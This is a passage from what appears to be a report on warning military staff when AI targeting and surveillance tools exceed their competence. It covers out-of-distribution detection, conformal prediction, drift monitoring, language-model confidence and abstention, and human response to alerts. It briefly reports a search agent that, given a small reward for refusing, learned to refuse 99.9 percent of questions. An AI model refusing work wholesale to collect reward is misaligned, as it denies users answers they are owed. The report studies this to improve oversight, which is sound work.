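| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | Everyday photographs, 10 categories | Handwritten digits | 100% | 0% |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | Everyday photographs, 1,000 categories | Textures | 97% | 18% |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | Everyday photographs, 1,000 categories | Objects outside those categories | 84% | 61% |
| Almansour and Tonguz | Aerial scenes | The same kinds of scenes from another collection | 77% | 85% |

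A method that improves detection of easy unfamiliar images doesn't necessarily improve detection of hard ones. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a method that made large gains on images very different from the training data, especially textures, but did consistently worse on the hardest images that resembled it. Military staffs mostly face the hard kind. People can spot a completely unrelated image without software, but a modified launcher or a familiar truck on unfamiliar ground is easy to miss.

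The last row of the table also shows a problem with flagging unfamiliar images for review. The classifier still labeled 84 percent of the new aerial scenes correctly, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would have sent analysts about five correct answers for every wrong one.

### Theoretical limits

Some of these failures would remain even with better engineering. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in general, no algorithm can approach the best possible performance on every kind of unfamiliar data that might turn up later, however much familiar data it learns from. One obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data. If a launcher under a canvas cover produces exactly the same image as a fuel truck, no amount of fuel-truck data will help the tool tell them apart.

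Fang and colleagues proved that, even without the overlap, a standard type of neural network can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but even small images have more possible versions than anyone could sample. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxed the standard to non-uniform learnability. Detection then became learnable in several cases where it had not been, but it remained impossible in some cases even without overlap.

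Fang and colleagues also show that detection is still learnable for images that differ clearly from the training data in both content and style, which fits the benchmark results. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Nobody can prove that a tool will always detect when it is out of its depth, so a developer should ask which changes a unit is likely to meet, such as snow, a new camera or a particular decoy, and test the detector on those.

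### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of possible labels and attaches a mathematical guarantee to the set. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains how to add it to any trained classifier.

Suppose a staff has 99 vehicle images with confirmed labels that the classifier did not see in training, and wants the prediction set to miss the true label no more than 10 percent of the time. For each image, the software computes a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label, so a high score means a bad answer. It then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − error target), rounded up, as the cut-off, where n is the number of images. Here that is 100 × 0.9, or the 90th smallest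 score.

If that score is 0.73, the software includes every label with a score of 0.73 or less for a new vehicle, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.27.

| Vehicle | Launcher | Fuel truck | Bus | Crane | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Launcher |
| **B** | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Launcher or fuel truck |
| **C** | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 | Empty |

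For vehicle B, an ordinary tool would have reported "launcher." From the set, the commander can see that a fuel truck is a real possibility, and the analyst knows which question to answer. The empty set for vehicle C is also a warning, because it means no label fits well enough.

If the new vehicle comes from the same distribution as the 99 calibration vehicles, the set is guaranteed to contain the true label with a probability between 0.90 and 0.91. This is because the new vehicle's true-label score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 in 100 chance of being at or below the cut-off. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is bad, but the sets will be larger.

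A distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new score is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere among the calibration scores. If snow makes the classifier worse, the scores for true labels will tend to be higher. If half of them exceed the 0.73 cutoff, the sets will contain the true label only half the time, but the software will still report 90 percent coverage.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) demonstrated this with tumor images in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*. They trained classifiers on slides from three hospitals, and the guarantee failed on slides from two others. It also failed when they kept the same hospitals but changed how common tumors were, so a new base rate is enough to break it. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored the guarantee. A military staff that has just entered a new valley can't confirm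 the identity of 1,000 vehicles the way a hospital can usually confirm the diagnoses for 1,000 images.

Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, and the sets contain the true label for 26 of the launchers and 874 of the other 950 vehicles. The total is 900, which meets the guaranteed 90 percent, but the sets miss the true label for almost half the launchers. In a skin-lesion test, Mehrtens and colleagues found that the sets covered harmless moles more often than guaranteed and melanomas less often. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When 10 percent of the test images came from altered data, standard methods reached 90 percent coverage overall but fell short on the images where the model was unreliable.

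The guarantee doesn't cover one-label sets separately, so it doesn't justify a commander acting on those and checking only the rest. Mehrtens and colleagues give an extreme example with only two labels. A system could reach 90 percent coverage by answering "either" in 90 percent of cases and giving a single wrong label in the other 10 percent, which would make all of its definite answers wrong. Conformal prediction therefore adds little for a question such as "valid target or not." It is more useful for identification among many labels. In *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025) found that it could give useful sets for seven kinds of events in drone footage, such as fires and floods, even with few labeled examples.

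Online versions of conformal prediction adjust the cut-off as results come in. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that when data shift in unknown, possibly abrupt ways, these methods guarantee coverage only on average over the whole stream. A tool could meet that guarantee while being too cautious during a quiet month and badly overconfident on the first day of an offensive. These methods also need the true label soon after each prediction, and a headquarters often can't get it that quickly.

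### Monitoring a data stream for drift

Software can also look for changes in the incoming data as a whole. It compares the features of a batch of recent images with those of a reference set and raises an alarm if the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If half of the reference images are below a certain brightness, and 90 percent of this morning's are, the gap at that brightness is 0.40.

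Pooling images makes small changes detectable. Almansour and Tonguz compared windows of 16, 32 and 64 aerial images and found that larger windows generally detected the change more often, although one test did well even with 16. They measured detection rates only on windows that had shifted, so the rates don't show how often the tests would raise false alarms. At a conventional 5 percent false-alarm rate, a tool that receives 10,000 images a day in windows of 64 would raise about eight false alarms.

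A window of 64 images also takes almost 11 minutes to fill if a drone sends one image every ten seconds. A single new launcher among 63 ordinary trucks will barely affect the statistics, so drift monitoring is better for detecting that the season or the camera has changed than for judging one target.

An alarm also doesn't show whether the change makes the tool less reliable. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. It used conformal prediction sets, which are ranges of possible answers, calibrated to contain the true answer 90 percent of the time. Coverage, the share of sets that contained the true answer, fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and 77.1 points on another. Standard drift statistics detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their values were almost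 unrelated to how much coverage each task lost.

A model's reliance on its single most important input predicted the damage better, with a rank correlation of 0.83. This makes sense because a model that depends on one clue fails when that clue changes. The finding comes from business records and a particular kind of decision-tree model, and the relationship was much weaker for neural networks, so it may not carry over to imagery. It still suggests asking, after a drift alarm, what the model depends on, such as the snow in the husky example.

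### Language models

A language model's output isn't limited to a fixed list of labels, so most of these methods need adapting. The easiest approach is to ask the model for its answer and the probability that the answer is correct.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, did this with 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions. Some questions were unanswerable without being there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who guessed among four options and honestly reported 25 percent would score 0.1875, and lower is better. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105. The worst scored 0.367, and five of the 15 did worse than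 honest guessing. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so a good accuracy figure doesn't remove the need for a calibration test.

Stated confidence is least reliable on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and often underconfident on easy ones. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select open mathematical problems that it rated at least 50 percent likely to be within its reach. Its average estimate for the 87 problems in the main analysis was 62 percent, but it solved nine, or 10 percent.

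Choosing problems for their high estimates favors overestimates, so the gap between estimated and actual success may be smaller across all problems. But a staff that asks a model for its most promising leads selects in the same way. The estimates still helped rank the problems. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or higher, compared with five of the other 70. A headquarters could similarly use a model's stated confidence to decide which leads to examine first, without treating the numbers as probabilities.

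Small models' stated confidence is less reliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop without a network connection, state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. A model's internal activity may still indicate how likely it is to be right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated signals of accuracy there that the models' stated confidence didn't reflect. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven, but this requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models usually lack.

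#### Agreement across repeated answers

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary in meaning. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes it, software groups answers that imply each other, finds the share p of answers in each group, and computes the *semantic entropy*, −Σ p log p. If a model identifies a building as a barracks six times, a school three times and a clinic once, the entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

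Asking a model the same question ten times and comparing the answers detects answers that it makes up afresh each time. It misses errors that the model repeats, as *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out. If the model looks up the building in an outdated database, all ten answers will agree because they come from the same record. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a small, older model gave the identical wrong answer ten times out of ten in about 12 percent of its hallucinations. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC of only 60 percent alone, but combining it with 30 other signals raised this to 82 percent in the best run.

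#### Trained abstention

Developers can also train a model to answer "I don't know." *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, so answering scores higher than abstaining only when p is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 10, the threshold is 0.91, the same as for striking the ammunition store, because in both cases an error counts ten times as much as a missed opportunity.

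Training doesn't reliably teach a tool to refuse when it is out of its depth. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a search agent given a fixed reward of just 0.05 for refusing learned to refuse 99.9 percent of the time. According to *KARL* (2026), this happens because most answers are wrong early in training, so the model earns more reward by abstaining than by trying and stops learning to answer. Other approaches avoid this problem. When 20 percent of the training examples in *To Answer or to Abstain* showed a refusal, the agent refused 13 percent of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 53 to almost 60 percent, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 53 to 51 percent.

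*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) produced a model that declined 55 percent of questions in one factual test and 28 percent in a test of advanced science, with a relative accuracy loss of less than 15 percent. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. These gains are useful, but they were measured on questions with known answers, so a model that has learned to decline obscure trivia may still speculate about why an enemy column has stopped.

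### Errors that look normal

An enemy can make an unfamiliar object look familiar. A good inflatable launcher resembles the launchers in the training data, so the classifier reports high confidence, several models give the same label, the measured distance from the training data is small, and the conformal set contains one label. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, notes that adversarial images, which are altered to fool a model, can produce high confidence even when they show something unknown. More computation on the same image is unlikely to help, but a different kind of sensor, such as a thermal camera, might, because an inflatable launcher has no warm engine.

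Ordinary errors can look normal too. Lehmann and colleagues counted the damaged images whose features had moved more than usual but that the model mislabeled with over 90 percent confidence. These made up about 14 percent of images for models pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures and 6 percent for models pretrained on everyday photographs. They suggest that a distance measure might catch errors that confidence scores miss. But the features of the satellite models also changed less when the images got worse, which could give such a measure less to detect.

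In other cases the classifier is right but the records are out of date. It may correctly identify a building as having the shape of a barracks, with 99 percent confidence, while the database entry that lists soldiers there is ten years old. None of the methods above checks the date of the entry. Outdated records of this kind seem to have contributed to the Minab strike.

Checks on the inputs can be much simpler than out-of-distribution detection, because they compare known facts with fixed limits.

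| Check | What the software compares | Example of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Data age** | When someone last confirmed each record, and how quickly that kind of fact changes | Use of building last confirmed ten years ago |
| **Sensor health** | Noise, focus, cloud cover, clock and position against their normal ranges | Camera out of focus since 09:40 |
| **Missing sources** | The sources that should have contributed and those that did | No radar coverage north of the river |

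Suppose 3 percent of buildings of a certain type change use each year. A record then has a 91 percent (0.97³) chance of still being right after three years, and a 74 percent chance after ten. Even with 99 percent confidence in the building's shape, the chance that both the shape and the record are right is about 90 percent after three years, just below the threshold for striking in the ammunition example. The 3 percent is invented, and the real rate would be higher in a town that people are fleeing, but a rough estimate is better than treating every record as current.

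A useful record needs separate dates for when someone last observed the fact and when someone last edited the entry. When staff copy a record into a new system, the software may stamp it with that day's date even though nobody has looked at the building.

Sensor checks can also replace some guesswork about confidence. Software can measure cloud cover directly and stop identifying vehicles when the cover exceeds the highest level at which testers have measured the tool's accuracy. A check for missing sources is especially valuable when the tool reports nothing in an area, because it can show whether any sensor was covering that area.

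Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders ask, among other things, how often data is updated. This relies on people to ask, but software could answer the question automatically for every target, at far less expense than training another model. The software couldn't find a record that was wrong from the start, or a source that nobody knew was relevant.

Using all these methods together would catch more problems but also produce more false warnings. If five independent checks each wrongly flag 5 percent of ordinary cases, together they will flag about 23 percent. At 5,000 targets a day, that is more than 1,100 unnecessary warnings. To keep the total near 5 percent, each check could flag only about 1 percent of ordinary cases, and would then miss more real failures.

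## Warning the human in time

Detecting a problem helps only if someone learns of it early enough to act. A competence alert is a message telling the human that the tool can no longer give inferences of adequate quality. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, want a machine to communicate such limits in the moment rather than leave them to a terms-of-use document.

### Choosing a threshold

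The software that looks for problems produces a score, and someone has to set the threshold for sending an alert. Signal detection theory describes the tradeoff, in which a lower threshold catches more real problems but also raises more false alarms.

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 analyses a day and 20 of them are beyond its competence.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of the 20 caught** | 80% | 50% |
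| **Share of the other 980 wrongly flagged** | 10% | 1% |
| **Problems caught** | 16 | 10 |
| **Problems missed** | 4 | 10 |
| **False alarms** | 98 | About 10 |
| **Total alerts** | 114 | About 20 |
| **Share of alerts that are right** | 14% | 50% |

The sensitive setting catches six more problems and raises 88 more false alarms, so it is better if missing a problem is more than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. That is surely true when the next step is a strike, but it may not be for a routine count of trucks on a road.

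This assumes that analysts check every alert. At ten minutes each, the 114 daily alerts from the sensitive setting take 19 hours of analysts' time, and the 20 from the strict setting take a little over three. If the analysts properly check only half of the 114, they will find about eight of the problems, fewer than the ten they would find by checking all 20. The sensitive setting catches more only if they properly check at least 63 percent of its alerts.

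*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) notes that the designer of an alarm usually sets its threshold. But a designer doesn't know how many analysts are on shift tonight or what the headquarters will do with the analyses. The developer should fill in a table like the one above with test results, and the commander should choose a threshold from it with the intelligence officer's advice. There is a case for higher headquarters setting a minimum sensitivity for strikes, because an exhausted staff will be tempted to lower the sensitivity to get fewer alerts.

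The choice is easier in alerts per day than in percentages. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that uses sound to warn drivers of hazards they can't see. The system fixes a tolerable false-alarm rate, then sets its threshold to catch as many hazards as possible within that rate. Rates of 1, 2 and 5 percent, which sound similar, produced 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour, so even the lowest rate meant nearly one a minute. These figures are rough because they come from only about six minutes of hazard-free recordings.

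The number of alerts also changes with conditions. If snow puts 200 of the 1,000 analyses beyond the tool's competence, the sensitive setting will send 240 alerts, two-thirds of them right. A single warning about the snow would then be more useful than separate alerts about vehicles.

### False alarms and ignored warnings

Hospitals already have a problem with overly sensitive alarms. Alarm fatigue was the most frequently mentioned problem in the studies covered by *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice*. The review reports that emergency nurses hear an average of 150 to 200 alarms per shift, of which 72 to 99 percent are false. The sensitive setting is in the middle of that range, with 86 percent of its alerts false.

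Dixon and colleagues compared the effects of false alarms and misses. They had 32 students steer with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In 40 of 80 trials there was a fault, meaning the gauge left its safe range. One group had no alarm, another had a perfect one, and the other two had alarms that were right in 60 percent of trials. One of these alarms caught every fault but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a fault. The other never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

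| Alarm | Average time to respond to a fault | Ability to tell faults from normal readings (d′, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect** | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| **None** | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| **Prone to misses** | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |
| **Prone to false alarms** | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |

Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms did worse than students with no alarm. They took longer to respond to real faults, probably because they double-checked the gauge, and they still wrongly agreed with about a third of the false alarms. They also steered worse while the alarm was silent. This alarm never missed a fault, so they could safely have ignored the gauge then, but they seem to have stopped trusting the alarm altogether.

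Misses can still do harm at a headquarters. The students knew which kind of error their alarm made, so those with the miss-prone alarm could compensate by watching the gauge. Nobody can watch the thousand analyses that way, so a problem that triggers no alert will usually go unnoticed. The exact figures are also uncertain because each group had only about eight students.

A newer study suggests that even fairly reliable warnings can be useless. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed dashcam videos to 46 drivers. Every video contained a hazard, and a beep often warned of it. On average, drivers located the hazard 77 milliseconds after it began if the beep came half a second early, and 289 milliseconds after it began if the beep came at the same time. Another 48 drivers then watched videos with and without hazards, so some beeps were false.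 The beeps no longer made drivers faster or more accurate at finding real hazards, even in the group where 80 percent of the beeps were right.

These drivers already located about 93 percent of hazards, so they had little room to improve. Some other simulator studies have found that people benefit from imperfect warnings. Still, neither setting in the example comes close to being right 80 percent of the time.

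Analysts who filter alerts remove false alarms but also some real ones. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) modeled a team that reviews alerts about attacks on computer networks. When the team could review every alert instead of about one in eight, the false-alarm rate after review fell from 12.6 to 0.7 percent. But the share of attacks detected also fell, from 97.1 to 88.5 percent, because of the model's assumption that analysts wrongly dismiss one real alert in ten.

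### Confidence displays

A tool could instead display its confidence continuously and leave people to judge when to worry. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. The researchers told half the pilots only how reliable the system was overall, and showed the other half its confidence as it changed. The second group had significantly fewer ice-related stalls and estimated the system's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

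This is the best result for confidence displays, but many of the pilots reported that they always rejected low-confidence advice, which meant rejecting it even when it was right (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*).

Tatasciore and colleagues' own experiment found no overall benefit from showing people the software's confidence. In 200 simulated missions, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles with the help of software that was right 75 percent of the time. About half of the students saw a label rating the software's confidence as "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned that these labels meant 90 and 60 percent.

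| | "Highly confident" | "Somewhat confident" |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct advice that students accepted** | 91% | 87% |
| **Wrong advice that students rejected** | 64% | 74% |

The labels made students more skeptical of the less certain advice, as intended. But the labels also led them to reject more good advice, and to accept more bad advice when the software was highly confident. Overall, they did no better than students who saw no labels.

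Showing how the software had scored each vehicle worked better. Students accepted 91 percent of correct advice instead of 86 percent, and made correct decisions about a second faster. But a competence alert is meant to help people reject wrong advice, and the students did not get noticeably better at that.

Such results occur partly because the cases that are hard for the machine are often hard for people too. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which confidence scores changed which recommendations people accepted but, for this reason, didn't improve their decisions. A low confidence score helps an analyst who can consult another source, but one who has only the same blurry picture still has to guess.

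More detailed warnings about uncertainty don't solve the problem. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment with language models, found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more without helping them find its errors. Marking uncertainty about the relations within an answer made people less likely to click on links or search the web, apparently because they treated the markings as a substitute for checking. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining the AI's uncertainty had no effect on people's confidence in their decisions, which averaged 5.78 out of 7 with or without the explanation.

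People can also overlook a display when conditions change. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment in which people worked with a drone that inspected roads for potholes. When bad weather obscured the screen, sound effects made the change obvious and a gauge showed that the drone had become much less reliable. People who had only the gauge kept relying on the drone, although they would have done better by inspecting the road themselves. Those who also received an active prompt were better at telling potholes from ordinary road in the bad weather, though the groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. A headquarters that wants people to notice a change in reliability should therefore interrupt them with a prompt as well as show the change on a gauge.

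### What an alert should contain

An interruption is more useful if it helps someone decide what to do next. Dreslin and Baweja conclude from their review of the research that people benefit most from learning why a system is uncertain, including the source and scope of the problem, not just that it is uncertain. A good alert from a surveillance tool in sudden snow would have four parts.

| Part | Example | What happens without it |
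|---|---|---|
| **What changed** | Snow has covered the northern valley since 03:10, and nobody has tested vehicle identification in snow | Staff can't judge how serious the problem is or when it will end |
| **Which conclusions it affects** | The 14 vehicle types reported there since 03:10 | People who have already used a label don't know to go back |
| **What still holds** | The number and position of the vehicles, which come from radar | Staff throw away good information along with the bad |
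| **Whom to ask** | The imagery analyst on duty, then the officer who drove through the valley last week | Everyone assumes that someone else is checking |

The pilots who rejected all low-confidence advice show why the third part matters, though it is easy to leave out. An officer who knows only that the tool is "degraded" must ignore either the warning or the tool.

The alert should describe the problem without dictating a new conclusion. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an experiment with 27 pilots, again on icing. Some had a display that described the situation, and others had one that told them what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially with the display that gave instructions. Since many competence alerts will be false alarms, "vehicle identification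 is untested in snow" is a safer message than "treat these vehicles as civilian."

Plain facts are also harder to misread than statements of probability. Dreslin and Baweja cite a 2025 study by Dhami and colleagues in which intelligence analysts interpreted both verbal and visual expressions of probability inconsistently.

### Who should receive it

The National Academies committee says a team has *team situation awareness* when every member knows what they need to know for their own job. The officer preparing the strike needs to know about the snow, even if someone else in the building already does.

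The warning should normally go first to the analyst on the case, who can look at the footage. If the problem affects a whole area or sensor, the intelligence officer should also be told, because the solution may be to move a drone or stop using the tool there. The commander should be told only when a pending decision depends on an affected conclusion, because a commander who received all 114 alerts would probably start ignoring them.

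An alert also has to reach people who used the tool's output before anyone knew about the problem. If three target folders already contain vehicle labels from the snowy valley, the folders' owners need the alert too. This requires a record of where each output went. The National Academies committee recommends mapping which later processes would suffer if an AI system degraded or failed. In 2022, the committee found that the Pentagon had no system for regularly checking its AI for drift or for telling operators how well a tool suited their current problem.

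Finally, somebody has to acknowledge the alert. Chiou and Lee propose that a machine should detect when a person has missed a relevant signal, and then act or notify someone. In a headquarters, if the duty analyst hasn't opened an alert within five minutes, it could go to the shift supervisor. This is one of several criteria they were still developing into a test, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

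### If nobody answers

The software needs a default action for alerts that nobody has dealt with. It can withhold the doubtful output, show it with a warning label, or return the whole task to analysts.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found that withholding an AI's predictions can have a serious side effect, even though it seems the safest option. They asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients described in written cases. Each patient could have any combination of three illnesses, and an AI predicted separately whether each illness was present. For some clinicians, the researchers replaced the AI's wrong predictions, and a few correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you."

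| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| **Wrong predictions shown** | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| **Wrong predictions withheld** | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions got rid of nearly all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Before seeing any of the AI's predictions, the clinicians who would get this message had to confirm that it expressed no opinion about whether the patient was ill. Some may still have taken it to mean that the patient was not ill. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by only 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, although the experienced group differed in other ways too.

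The equivalent mistake in surveillance would be to treat a valley as empty because the tool has stopped labeling it. Language models can also make a situation seem safe when it isn't. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) found that models without access to official weather alerts gave false reassurance in 26 of 69 cases in which an alert was in force. They described calm or unremarkable conditions, or wrote that there was no immediate threat, but never denied that there was an alert.

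Withholding advice can also change how people treat the tool's later advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight financial decisions with an AI. For some of them, the AI gave no advice on two randomly chosen decisions. Among people who rated themselves as financially skilled, acceptance of the AI's later advice was 53.3 percent for those who had missed advice and 38.2 percent for those who had received it every time. Among everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower for those who had missed advice, at 68.1 percent compared with 73.4 percent.

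Experienced analysts may therefore listen more to an AI that sometimes stays silent, since they seem to find constant advice tiring. This helps only if the later advice is good, as it always was in this experiment.

The best default for a doubtful output depends on what the output is for. If a doubtful identification supports a strike, the software should mark it and keep it visible, but block it from moving toward approval until a named person clears it. It should send a warning of a possible attack on friendly troops immediately, marked as doubtful, because withholding it could leave them unprepared. It can mark a doubtful routine count and leave it in the analysts' queue. For strikes, the worst default would be to proceed unless someone objects, because a busy analyst's silence would then count as approval.

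### Taking over an unfamiliar case

Returning a task to an analyst works only if the analyst can take it over. The National Academies committee uses Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A sudden handover usually gives the analyst only the first level.

Suppose a tool has followed a vehicle for six hours when clouds arrive and its confidence drops. The analyst who takes over sees a truck beside a house but doesn't know where the truck has been, whether the tool confused it with another truck at a crossroads, or who got out two hours ago. Learning this from the recording might take 15 minutes. If the commander needs an answer in five, the analyst has formally taken over the case but can do little more than repeat the tool's last conclusion.

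Staff also cannot rely on an earlier failure to keep people watchful. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) studied people in a driving simulator who could do other things while the car drove itself but sometimes had to take over. When the automation failed, their trust fell immediately and they watched the road more, but their trust later recovered fully.

When AI works too fast or on too much data for its human supervisors to follow, the committee doesn't expect them to step in before an error occurs. They may still be able to turn the system off or change how it behaves. For example, a headquarters could suspend vehicle identification across the valley when the snow starts, which is much more realistic than catching each bad label.

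### Early and staged warnings

An earlier warning gives the analyst time to prepare. Suppose testers have measured the tool's accuracy in cloud cover of up to 40 percent. If the cover is now 25 percent and rising by 5 points every ten minutes, it will pass the tested limit in half an hour. A warning now would let an analyst open the feed and review the vehicle's route before having to take over.

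The drawback of an early warning is that the cloud may clear, making it a false alarm. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* notes that an alert that comes too early is more likely to be false, and that false alerts make people less willing to respond to the next one. So early warnings should call only for small steps, such as opening a video feed, which takes a few minutes. Stopping an operation could have far more serious consequences.

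The same idea makes it less necessary to choose between the two thresholds. The software could interrupt an analyst for the 20 alerts that pass the strict threshold and quietly mark the other 94 that pass only the sensitive one. Analysts would then deal with ten of the 20 problems promptly. Another six would carry a mark that someone might notice before a decision, and the software would miss the other four.

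The evidence for graded warnings is mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues cite studies in which alarms with several levels worked better than on-off alarms, and others in which graded estimates of certainty made no difference. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* proposes that support which changes in predefined, reversible steps will work better than a sudden transfer of control, except when harm is too close to wait. This is sensible, but the paper presents it as a hypothesis to be tested in experiments.

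### Losing the warning on the way up

An analyst may understand a tool's warning, but that warning may never reach the commander. For example, the tool may report "launcher, 72 percent, identification untested in snow." The analyst writes "probable launcher," the intelligence summary lists "one launcher," and the briefing slide shows a launcher symbol on a map. Nobody has lied, but each person has shortened the message for a busier reader.

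Dreslin and Baweja describe a similar loss in the *Vincennes* disaster. The ship's data sources conflicted about the aircraft's identity, altitude and intentions, but officers reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship and therefore attacking.

Uncertainty also grows when a conclusion has several parts. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a vehicle is a launcher, a 90 percent chance that it is the one that fired yesterday, and an 80 percent chance that it is still there. A summary could fairly call each of these claims likely. But if the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 65 percent, far below the 91 percent threshold for striking in the ammunition example.

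Software could prevent much of this by attaching the alert to the output and copying it into every summary, folder and slide that uses the output. Only a named person could remove the alert, and they would have to record why. The commander's slide would then show a launcher symbol with the words "identification untested in snow, not yet checked."

The slide would also need to distinguish an output that passed the competence checks from one that never went through them. Otherwise, a crashed detector would look the same as a day without problems.

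## How people in uniform rely on machine advice

A warning on the commander's slide helps only if the commander gives it the right weight. Most experiments on this have used students, drivers, doctors or pilots, and soldiers may behave differently. In a few recent experiments, military personnel showed more reluctance to follow machines than blind faith in them, but all of these experiments were much simpler than work in a headquarters.

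### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers, to identify aircraft. Of 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, 236 took part for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians from an earlier survey in nine countries, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

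Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They practiced five times with feedback, then identified ten more aircraft under a time limit. In the last five rounds, the researchers allowed less time and hid more of the aircraft.

After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice and could change their answer or keep it. The researchers told them that the adviser was either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst," and that it was either extensively tested and trained for these conditions or still in testing. The advice was right about half the time regardless of the description.

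Kahn and colleagues measured over-reliance using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see for themselves whether the advice was right.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| **Trials analyzed** | 516 | 1,592 |
| **Followed wrong advice** | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| **Rejected correct advice, as the paper counts it** | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| **Estimated chance of following wrong advice when it came** | 8.3% | 18.2% |

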